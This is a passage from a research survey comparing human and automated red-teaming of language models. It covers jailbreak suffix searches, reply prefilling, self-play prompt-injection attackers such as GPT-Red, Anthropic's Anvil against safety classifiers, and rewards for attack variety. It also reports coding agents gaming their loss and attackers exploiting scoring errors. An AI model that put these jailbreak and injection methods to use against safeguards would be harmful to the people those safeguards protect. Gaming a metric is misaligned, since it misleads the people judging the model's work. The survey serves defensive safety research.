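| R2D2, standard template | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, template with an example | 90% | 100% | – |

The template's effectiveness varied widely across models. It was enough by itself to jailbreak GPT-3.5 Turbo but failed on the Llama models, where the measured gains came from random search. On GPT-4o, the standard template never succeeded, and adding random search hardly helped. Andriushchenko and colleagues then rewrote the template for GPT-4o, which raised the success rate to 72% before any search.

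The reused suffix doubled the success rate on Llama 2 7B without new human knowledge. Like the time prior in attacks on image models, it carries information from one search to the next.

The main comparison does not include random search without a template. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) test a method close to this, called RAILS, in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*. RAILS also changes tokens at random but uses no template. It succeeded on 90.2% of requests on Llama 2 7B, compared with 82.0% for the template-based search. On Llama 3 8B, RAILS succeeded on 92.7% and the template-based search on 95.0%. On three less guarded models, RAILS succeeded on every request, while the template-based search succeeded on 78.0% to 87.8%.

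RAILS had a larger search budget than the template-based search. In one test it tried about 614,000 candidate suffixes, whereas the template-based search used at most 100,000 steps and usually far fewer. Nurlanov and colleagues also took the template-based results from earlier papers. On the Llama models, the template probably saved a lot of searching but didn't uncover failures that a search without it would miss.

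Knowledge of the target mattered more on R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained on requests followed by a suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues realised that the standard template followed by a suffix has much the same structure, so they switched to a template containing an example of a model complying. That template jailbroke R2D2 on 90% of requests without any search, although it worked less well on models such as Llama 2. This looks like mismatched generalisation, since R2D2 had learned to refuse one structure and not another. TAP also jailbroke R2D2 more than half the time without information about how the model was trained, so human insight was not the only way to find these failures, though it was the fastest.

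Knowledge of the product widened the range of attacks that could be tried on the Claude models of the time. Anthropic didn't publish the probabilities of its models' words, so random search had no score to optimize. But its interface let users write the first words of the model's reply, which a search over user messages could not have tried, however long it ran. On Claude 3 Opus, this attack succeeded on all 50 requests, while suffixes found on GPT-4 succeeded on none.

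### Adding human strategies to an agent's own

An attacking model can also build up knowledge as it works. Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN-Turbo compares pairs of its own attempts. If one scored higher, a language model describes what changed, and the system stores the description as a strategy. When a target later gives a similar reply, the system looks up the strategies that helped before.

Liu and colleagues ran the system with and without seven strategies that people had published in academic papers. They added these either at the start or after the system had gone 3,000 attempts without finding a new strategy. These are the success rates for three combinations of attacker and target:

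| Attacker and target | No human strategies | Added at the start | Added late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B against Llama 2 7B | 36.6% | 38.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3 70B against Llama 2 7B | 34.3% | 36.3% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3 70B against GPT-4 Turbo | 88.5% | 90.2% | 93.4% |

The human strategies helped every time, but only by about 2 percentage points when added at the start and 4 to 5 when added later. In a fourth combination, Gemma 7B against GPT-4 Turbo, adding them late apparently raised the success rate from 73.8% to 81.9%. But Liu and colleagues report 83.8% in their main results for the same attacker and target without human strategies, so this gain may not be real.

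Adding strategies late seems a fair test. The system kept searching afterwards, but it had already stopped finding anything new, so more time alone would probably have achieved little. Each library also grew by 12 to 14 strategies after people added seven, which suggests that the system combined the new ideas with its own.

The experiment measures only what seven published tricks add to the attacking models' learned priors, which may well have drawn on human discussions of persuasion, role-play and jailbreaks. These small gains therefore don't mean that human knowledge is of little use.

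AutoDAN-Turbo needs many queries to build its own library of attack strategies. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 70B, it used only eight queries per request, but only after 60,000 queries of preparation. Spread over HarmBench's 400 text requests, the preparation adds 150 queries per request, nearly six times PAIR's entire query budget. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate was 67%, compared with 60% for PAIR. The preparation is worthwhile only if the team reuses the library, which Liu and colleagues found also works on other models and requests.

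### Giving an agent a library of earlier attacks

AI agents can now design jailbreak search methods. In *Claudini* (2026), a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and results of 33 published attacks, wrote a new one, tested it under a fixed computing budget, and repeated this about 100 times. The agent wrote programs that search for jailbreak suffixes, rather than the suffixes themselves, and all of the programs had full access to the target model.

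The agent developed its best program on a single request. The program then jailbroke GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks messages for harmful content, on 80% of 40 new requests, compared with 47.5% for the best published attack.

In the second test, the agent's task was to make three small models output ten random tokens, a goal unrelated to harm. *Claudini* then tried the resulting program on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an unrelated model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The program succeeded on all 50 tasks, while the best published attack reached 82% even after automatic tuning. The agent had no information about this target or its defence, so the improvement came entirely from a better generic search.

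That search still depended on a different kind of human knowledge, the library of 33 existing attacks. When the Claude agent started with only GCG, its best loss on the random-token task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library (lower is better). An agent running on GPT-5.5 reached 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it. The value of earlier work may be even larger, because the agents without the library still had internet access. The Claude agent used it to find another published method, while the GPT-5.5 agent mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

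Most of the progress in *Claudini* came from combining and tuning published ideas. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck. In AutoAdvExBench, by contrast, giving an agent the paper on a defence did not improve its results. Working code with known scores may be easier for an agent to build on than a written description, and *Claudini* also used much newer models.

The agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the attack. The suffix was longer than the target text, so GPT-5.5 placed the target text in the suffix from the start. This gave the lowest loss on new random targets, but on Meta-SecAlign the method did worse than the tuned published attacks. Late in one run, the Claude agent began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and trying many random seeds. Its reported loss fell sharply, but the attack didn't work better on new requests.

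### Choosing what to aim for

Most suffix attacks have a similar weakness because they aim for an agreeable opening rather than a harmful reply. A model can open agreeably and then refuse or write something harmless. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which GCG found a suffix that gave the desired opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 7B, but the model completed its reply harmlessly.

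Andriushchenko and colleagues saw the same problem with long suffixes. With 60 tokens, their search often produced the agreeable first word, but the model then answered an unrelated request. Geisler and colleagues found the opposite error, in which replies began with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer. A search for agreement does not target such replies.

Geisler and colleagues therefore changed the objective. Theirs maximises the average harm score of the replies that the model would actually give. At each step they collect up to four replies, *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, and a judge model gives each a score *R* between 0 and 1. The search then tries to increase

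Σ [*R*(*y*ᵢ) − average score of the other replies] × log P(*y*ᵢ | attack).

This makes the more harmful replies more likely and the others less likely. The judge's scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, which would give the search little guidance, so Geisler and colleagues also score the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply.

They kept GCG's other settings the same and tested both objectives on 200 HarmBench requests:

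| Model | Agreeable opening | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

Most of the improvement is probably real, though part of it could come from fooling the judge, since the same judge steered the attack and decided whether it had succeeded. Mazeika and colleagues warn against this. Geisler and colleagues also tried the new objective with a version of projected gradient descent for text, where a different judge steered the search. Success still rose from 54% to 84% on Gemma 7B and from 57% to 69% on Llama 3, though only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

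The method keeps the agreeable opening as one of its four replies, which gives the search a direction before the model has produced anything harmful. The large gains on Llama 3 came when the search could also use replies that the model had produced. Adding a harmful reply, once one had appeared, raised success from 34% to 56%, and adding the model's most likely reply raised it to 73%. The agreeable opening, a human guess about how models fail, was useful as a starting point but held the search back when it was the only goal.

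Changing the objective also mattered more than having gradients. On Llama 3, random changes to the suffix, selected using the new objective, beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. Nurlanov and colleagues found something similar on Llama 2 with 250,000 evaluations for each method. Plain random search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. Their full method, which saved candidates from the whole search and had a judge choose among them, reached about 80%. Half of the saved candidates were those with the lowest loss, and the other half came from random points in the search. This worked better than saving only the candidates with the lowest loss, which tended to be near copies of each other.

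Because their search didn't use gradients, Nurlanov and colleagues could also attack several models at once, even if the models split text into tokens differently. The suffixes they found this way worked on 51.2% of requests to Gemini Pro, which the search had never queried, versus 12.5% for GCG's. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) notes that some handwritten jailbreaks also work on many models but that gradient search finds few such jailbreaks, and proposes removing unnecessary constraints from the search.

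### Why published rates disagree

Published success rates differ widely even for the same method on the same model. For GCG on Llama 2 7B, Geisler and colleagues report 32% and Nurlanov and colleagues report 45%, while Andriushchenko and colleagues quote an earlier result of 54%. The studies used different requests, judges and settings. Many papers claim that a new method is better based on a difference smaller than these 22 percentage points.

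The persuasion attack shows how much the number of tries can matter. Its designers reported a 92% success rate on Llama 2 7B, but Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that this took ten attempts per request and that the first attempt succeeded 46% of the time. HarmBench tested only five of the techniques and reports 2.7%. Averaged over all of HarmBench's models, this version succeeded less often than plain requests. Whether a list of human persuasion techniques seems to help find failures therefore depends on which paper one reads.

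Measured success rates can also depend heavily on the judge and on the length of the reply. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Claude 2.1 by writing the opening of its reply. With one attempt per request, GPT-4 counted 14% as successes and a simple rule-based judge counted 68%. With up to 100 attempts, the figures were 100% and 86%, though GPT-4's included a number of false positives. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens the model generates could shift success rates by up to 30%, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

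Tuning can also distort a comparison. In *Claudini*, automatic tuning cut the loss of the best published attack on the random-token task from 3.78 to 1.70. A carefully tuned new attack may therefore beat an older one with default settings, even if the new attack's central idea adds nothing.

Results on old models also mislead because developers read the same papers as attackers. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to focus on blocking agreeable openings, since so many published attacks are designed to elicit them. If they are right, such attacks will look weaker over time even if the models have other weaknesses. A version of Llama 3 8B with *circuit breakers*, a defence meant to interrupt harmful replies as the model produces them, already shows this pattern. On this model, GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with its usual objective and 23% with the harm score as its objective. Hughes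 and colleagues succeeded on 52% using only random changes to the text and 10,000 tries.

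## Contests between human and automated attackers

People and programs sometimes attack the same systems under similar rules, so their success rates can be compared more directly than rates from separate papers. These contests are only a rough test of task-specific priors against generic objectives, because a human contestant may know nothing about the defence, while an attacking language model has a learned prior and often instructions from its designers.

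The result can also depend on what each attacker is allowed to try. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack defended models over whole conversations. These attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench requests. Automated attacks had reportedly had single-digit success rates against the same defences, but they sent only one message each, so the study can't separate human skill from the advantage of having several turns.

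### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues used gradients, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human attackers to break 12 published defences. They chose the attacks they expected to work best on each defence, so their automated results can't be used to rank the methods.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
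| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model to interrupt harmful replies | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
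| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters text with a separate detector | Search | About 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

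In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new attacks at a time, based on earlier attempts and the target's responses to them. A critic model scored each attack from 1 to 10, which provided more detailed feedback than success or failure alone.

The MELON result is close to a controlled test of a task-specific prior. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the planted text probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. Without any information about this defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B because it happened to find attacks that worked in only one of the two runs. Given the paper and the code, it quickly learned to write attacks that applied only to the user's real request, and its success rate rose to 95%.

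More than 500 people attacked eight of the 12 defences in a public contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. The challenges came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles office messages, travel bookings and similar work. Contestants wrote text that would appear in the result of one of the agent's tools, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and could then try again.

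The human attackers succeeded without knowing which model they faced or whether it had a defence, so their success provides little evidence about the value of studying a particular defence. It probably came more from their general experience of how language models fail and from the number of people who took part.

### Many people against one run

The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, each pairing a defence with a model. People collectively succeeded in all 29, while one run of the search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 20 (69%). Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two.

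The collective result counts a scenario as broken if any contestant broke it, so a crowd of weak attackers can look almost unbeatable. If each of 200 people has a 2% chance of breaking a scenario and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Usually fewer than 500 people attempted any one scenario, but the crowd still had many more independent starts than a single run of the search.

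Repeating the search would probably have broken more scenarios. If each scenario had a 69% chance of being broken in each run, three independent runs would break 97% of them. But the scenarios surely differ in difficulty, and more runs won't help where the search has almost no chance. Nasr and colleagues observed large differences between runs and expected restarts to raise the success rate substantially. They also found that most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so several short runs would probably break more scenarios than one long run.

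Counting queries doesn't remove the problem, because each person gets a separate query budget. People needed fewer queries than the search, and the best participant used as few as 50. But 200 people with 50 queries each have 10,000 between them, more than 12 times what the search had. A person also takes far longer to write an attack than a model does, so a comparison by hours might favour the search even when a comparison by queries doesn't.

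The share of submissions that succeed is an even worse measure of human ability. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard filtering the text. A filter is unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who submitted and how often they reused attacks that worked. The scoring rules encouraged reuse because shorter attacks earned more points, so contestants kept trimming ones that had already succeeded.

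The two sides also had different information and goals. The search could use the detector's confidence score to improve its next attempt, while contestants didn't know there might be a detector. To win points, contestants had to make the agent complete the user's original task as well as the attacker's, whereas the search only had to achieve the attacker's task. Nasr and colleagues used this easier standard for both sides when they compared them, but the contestants had been working towards the harder one.

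A fairer contest would give both sides the same feedback and the same definition of success. It would compare groups of equal size, such as ten randomly chosen contestants against ten independent runs, and report how many queries and hours each group used. Comparing groups of several sizes would also show whether people have an advantage that doesn't come from their greater numbers. Contestants would still differ in skill and motivation, and Nasr and colleagues note that people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

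### People with scripts

Automation seems to have an advantage on Crucible, a platform where people practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla et al., 2025) analysed about 214,000 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although only 5.2% of users automated their attacks. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, manual attackers who succeeded were often about five times as fast as automated ones.

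This compares people who used scripts with people who didn't, and the users chose which group to join. Someone able to automate an attack is probably a more skilled attacker. They may also have explored a challenge by hand, worked out what kind of weakness it had, and only then written a script to try the many remaining possibilities. In that case the person supplied the prior, and the script let them make more attempts. So the result is good evidence that skilled people benefit from automation, but weak evidence that a generic search can replace them.

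### An attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI has since trained an attacker on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that learned mainly to carry out prompt injections. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. The method is *self-play*, in which an attacker and a group of defending models train against each other:

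1. The system chooses a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and a defending model to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address.
3. The attacker tries possible attacks on the defender, studies the results and submits one final attack.
4. Programs and judge models reject the attack if it breaks the rules. Otherwise, the system inserts it and the defender continues its task.
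5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

The attacker's success rate fell and recovered repeatedly during training because it had to find a new kind of attack whenever the defenders learned to resist the old one. In a smaller controlled experiment, later versions of the attacker were better at breaking almost every version of the defender, including early ones, so the attacker wasn't simply forgetting old methods as it learned new ones.

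Self-play alone didn't prevent mode collapse. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the question-writing model of Perez and colleagues had done. Keeping the defender fixed while the attacker trained also made collapse more likely, and produced an attacker that was effective mainly against that defender. Wallace and colleagues got better results with many defenders that were strong against different kinds of attack, because the attacker had to find each one's weakness. They trained one early attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its target.

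The reward is generic in that, for every target, it depends only on whether a valid attack achieves the assigned goal. The other parts of the search contain a great deal of knowledge.

| Part of the search | What GPT-Red uses |
|---|---|
| Search space | Usually one tool result or a few files, at a place that the training system selects |
| Starting points | The user's latest message and the original text that the attack will replace or alter |
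| Proposal distribution | GPT-5.5's learned prior, further trained on attacks against many models |
| Objective | Success at the assigned goal |
| Oracle | A success check for each environment, plus checks that the attack obeys the rules |

OpenAI built most of the training environments from the tasks it uses to train its ordinary models, so GPT-Red trained on realistic emails, web pages, documents and code. A search with the same reward that started from random text in an artificial setting would almost certainly have done much worse.

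### GPT-Red against human attackers

Wallace and colleagues compared automated attackers with people using scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection challenge, a public contest in late 2025. They replaced the contestants' attacks with ones written by automated attackers, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5, with one attempt and no access to the defender, had about the same average success rate as the human attacks. It did much better when it could test its attacks on the defender first. GPT-Red had the highest success rate, well above that of the human attackers.

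Without any practice on the target, GPT-5.5 roughly matched people, so its learned prior must already contain much of what contestants knew about prompt injection. Feedback from the defender and special training each added to that prior. A second experiment isolated the effect of the training more clearly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red used the same tools to attack a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

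In the 29 shared scenarios, one success by anyone counted as a success for humans, but this comparison averages the human result over the attacks, so one brilliant contestant can't make up for many ordinary ones. GPT-Red had also trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, which may have included the GPT-5.1 defender. During training, it often had access to the probabilities of the defender's words, which outsiders attacking a finished product may not have. These differences could explain some of the change from a human victory in 2025 to a machine victory in 2026, but GPT-Red's lead is so large that they are unlikely to explain all of it.

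Wallace and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at every kind of red-teaming, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. This is likely because the training method fixes where the attack will go and what it should achieve before GPT-Red begins. A person can question both choices, for instance by noticing that an agent trusts a source nobody had considered a possible point of attack.

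GPT-Red can still discover new methods within those limits. Late in training, it began to write text that imitated the defender's private reasoning, and the defender continued the text as if the thoughts were its own. Human researchers in another group independently found the same weakness at about the same time, a rare documented case of automated search and human research finding the same kind of failure.

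GPT-Red also succeeded against a working product it hadn't trained on, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. Given a description of the machine and a simulation to practice on, it achieved all three assigned goals: cutting an item's price to 50 cents, ordering an expensive new item to sell at that price, and cancelling another customer's order. People had supplied the goals and the description, so the test didn't show whether GPT-Red could decide for itself what to look for.

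Some apparent successes during the development of these attackers were scoring errors, which a person looking for real weaknesses can recognise but a generic reward can't. In one environment, the rules forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. Nasr and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their reinforcement learning attack on StruQ, where repeating a phrase many times earned a high score without revealing much about the defence, so they checked their reported attacks by hand.

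OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which limits what can be concluded from later tests. The human attacks from the 2025 challenge never succeeded against the new model, apart from one scoring error, and GPT-Red itself succeeded less than 4% of the time. But the human attacks were old and the attackers had no chance to adapt them, while the model had been trained to resist GPT-Red. HarmBench found that R2D2 resisted the attack it had been trained against but not others, which is a reason for caution. Tests with new human attackers would be more independent.

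### Bug bounties against an automated system

A *bug bounty* pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic uses one to test its *classifiers*, separate models that block dangerous requests and replies. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic completed the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11.

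The comparison covered eight challenges and three generations of classifiers, for 24 combinations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties stayed open for weeks or months. The best human submission is a demanding standard because it pools the efforts of all the participants. Pooling might explain the human victory in the 29 scenarios, but it can't explain the automated system's success here.

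The system, called Anvil, runs many independent Claude agents in parallel. Researchers can give the agents starting strategies, such as splitting a request over several messages or writing it in a foreign language. Each agent then adapts its approach to the target's replies. These details come from *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 on Anthropic's description of the system. Anvil thus combines a learned prior, optional human priors and many restarts.

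Better search tools also matter. An earlier Anthropic system could return to a previous point in a conversation, but it couldn't probe the classifier's scores or explore complex strategies. With a similar budget, it completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 118 for Anvil. Bounty participants probably didn't have access to the classifier's scores either. These scores are especially useful for rewording or translating one request until it gets past the classifier. Anvil made at least five such attempts in a row in more than 84% of its cybersecurity sessions.

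Anvil also had an attacking model without its normal safeguards. When Anthropic switched those safeguards on, they blocked 97% of the red-team sessions, most of them at the first request. An outsider with only the public version of Claude therefore can't simply repeat what Anvil did. This matters when a company uses Anvil's success to estimate what real attackers can achieve, but not when it wants to find weaknesses before release.

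In a separate cybersecurity test, outside experts were given 24 combinations of tasks and protected models. They attempted 22 and reported success in 11, while Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and 3.5 hours to find its first successful attack. Anthropic accepted only two of the experts' successes. It rejected the other nine because the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run part of the attack. This rule makes sense for measuring whether one model's safeguards work, but it excludes a practical method that a criminal could use.

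In tests of whether attackers could extract a model's hidden reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. The experts took a little over 27 hours, which is roughly one request per second, so they must have been running scripts. As in the Crucible study, both sides used automation and differed in who or what chose the next attempt. The number of requests before a first success is a noisy measure because it depends partly on luck, but after about 102,200 requests Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The most serious leaks on each side were about equally severe.

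### Failures that only one side found

People won the early comparisons with defended models, but automated attackers have won the more recent ones, at least when someone else has specified the goal and the rules. This is partly because attacking models have improved, but the human side has also changed. Gray Swan, which runs public red-teaming contests, has found that today's agents take more technical skill to attack than the chatbots of 2024. The top performer on its original platform was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. Human results therefore depend heavily on who enters and whether the prizes attract people with the right skills. Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest offered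 $300,000, 15 times the prize money in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

Even a much weaker attacker is worth keeping if it finds failures the stronger one misses, so a team can't decide whether to drop an attacker just from knowing that it lost. Contest results rarely show whether the two sides found different failures. GPT-Red's comparison with people, for example, gives only average success rates.

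People collectively broke all 29 shared scenarios and the search broke 20, so there were nine that only people broke and none that only the search broke. The best individual broke about 22, but the totals don't show which ones, so the search may have broken as many as seven that this person missed, or none.

Anthropic's comparison provides more detail, but about attack strategies rather than individual failures. The researchers sampled the human and Anvil attacks on the biological weapons classifiers and had Claude describe the methods and group them into 54 strategies. Both sides used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six, as 智东西 reports. Anvil used 36 strategies to people's 48, but it beat or matched the best human result in every combination. It won mainly by carrying out familiar strategies better, with higher average scores on 21 of the 30 shared strategies.

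The strategies unique to Anvil also had a higher median score than those unique to people, 0.65 against 0.38. The human-only strategies may have been less useful, and some of them may appear in Anvil attacks outside the sample. But a low score could mean that people carried out a good idea badly, as they often seem to have done with the shared strategies. Anthropic could test this by giving Anvil the 18 human-only strategies as starting points and checking whether they lead to jailbreaks that it doesn't find without them.

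## Measurements of variety in automated red-teaming

Anthropic grouped attacks into strategies only after its comparison with bounty participants had ended. Other researchers measure variety while training an attacker, because the attacker can raise its success rate by using one strategy more often. A developer who then trains a model on thousands of these attacks may fix only one weakness and leave others open.

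### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

Several recent attacking models learn through *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same task, and each attack earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training program then calculates an *advantage* for each attack:

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

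It makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the attacker writes 16 messages to the shop's chatbot. In twelve, it appeals to an exception in the refund policy, and nine of these get a refund. In the other four, it pretends to be a manager, and one gets a refund. Each success has an advantage of about 0.77 and each failure about −1.29, so the advantages add up to +3.1 for the exception messages and −3.1 for the manager messages. The next group will probably contain more exception messages and fewer manager messages.

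The one successful manager message may have revealed a separate weakness, but it earns no extra reward for that. As manager messages become rarer, the attacker also has fewer chances to improve them. Once all 16 messages succeed, every advantage is zero, so nothing pushes the attacker to try something else. A rarely used strategy can also disappear through bad luck, even if it works as well as the others, because it can easily fail a few times in a row.

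Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three training runs. Tava regularly had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests and calculated how far apart the attacks' embeddings were (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). After 24 updates, the spread had fallen to 61% to 63% of its starting level, while the success rate on the first attempt had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs the spread first grew, to 141% and 166% of its starting level, so someone checking early would have concluded that variety was increasing. Tava chose when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the reported margins of error too narrow, but all three runs ended with a similar large drop.

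The defender in these runs was also learning, but the attacks still narrowed. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) finds that updating the defender only delays the narrowing, and that little difference remains by the 24th iteration. Training against many different defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, may work better than training against one that changes.

### Rewards for different wording

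An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for varying its attacks. Researchers usually measure variety by counting shared words or comparing embeddings. Some add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards less predictable wording. An attacker can earn all these rewards without finding a new strategy.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when the designers of RL-Hammer, an attacker that writes prompt injections, tried rewarding variety, the attacker responded by changing capital letters, rewording sentences and adding irrelevant text at the start. Task details such as email addresses and account numbers can also dominate a comparison of whole texts. Two injections that use the same trick on different accounts may then look less alike than they are.

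*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports a similar result for an entropy bonus. The attacker presented its requests as documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy work, but still relied on a narrow set of strategies. *CoFiBreak* (2026) points out that the distance between two embeddings also depends on what each attack asks for. It therefore rewards the attacker for using a variety of strategies from a fixed list, and finds 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best rival method. The list can't grow during training, so the attacker isn't rewarded for inventing new strategies.

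### PIPETTE

He and colleagues tested whether this repetition matters to a defender by running RL-Hammer and another attacker, PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer. PISmith also collected more successful injections, 7,132 compared with 4,282.

They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attacks that neither was trained on. The most effective attack against the copy trained on PISmith's injections hijacked it in 47.5% of tasks, while the most effective attack against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's succeeded in 27.5%. PISmith's injections were therefore the worse training data, even though PISmith had twice RL-Hammer's success rate as an attacker.

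He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had used a few strategies on more tasks, so they built an attacker with a reward for new strategies. PIPETTE's reward works as follows:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and writes a short explanation of how it redirects the agent, leaving out details of the task.
2. The system turns these explanations into embeddings and looks for 32 recurring strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. These form a dictionary.
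3. When a new injection succeeds, the system finds the dictionary entries that match it best. A grading model then rates how fully they explain the injection, on a scale that the system converts to between 0 and 1.
4. The attacker earns a coverage reward of success × (1 − explained share), on top of its ordinary reward for success. A failed injection earns nothing, so strange text doesn't pay unless it works.
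5. Every 25 training steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary. It keeps the old strategies and adds new ones, so a discovery soon stops earning extra.

The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most effective unseen attack hijacked after the model was trained on each collection. He and colleagues used both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies correct actions.

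| Model and training method | PISmith's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that this test is small. The main gap, between PISmith and RL-Hammer, is eight tasks, which could plausibly be due to chance, and the other gaps are only one or two tasks. PISmith's data gave the worse result in three of the four rows, but this is weak evidence that a larger collection can be worse. The evidence for PIPETTE is stronger because its attacks gave the best result in every row. It also had the highest success rate on the practice tasks, 70.54% on Qwen3-4B, so seeking variety didn't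 make it less effective.

He et al. deliberately chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the results don't estimate how often an agent would fail on ordinary tasks.

They also measured how well each attacker's dictionary explained a family of attacks it had never seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This fits their explanation, but PIPETTE was trained on the same kind of score, and they haven't checked the grading model against human judgments. The counts in the table don't depend on the grading model, but the three attackers also differed in how they sampled attacks and how many they collected, so the strategy reward may not explain the whole improvement.

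Rewards based on similarity can still be useful. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rewarded an attacker for writing text unlike a set of reference attacks. The attacker's success rate fell slightly in the domain it had trained on but rose in other domains. With some settings, though, the reward made training collapse.

### Novelty, generated goals and grids

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried to increase variety in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* by rewarding each new test case for low similarity to all earlier ones, in both words and embeddings. A repeated test case therefore earns less each time. They also added an entropy bonus and a penalty for drifting away from natural language.

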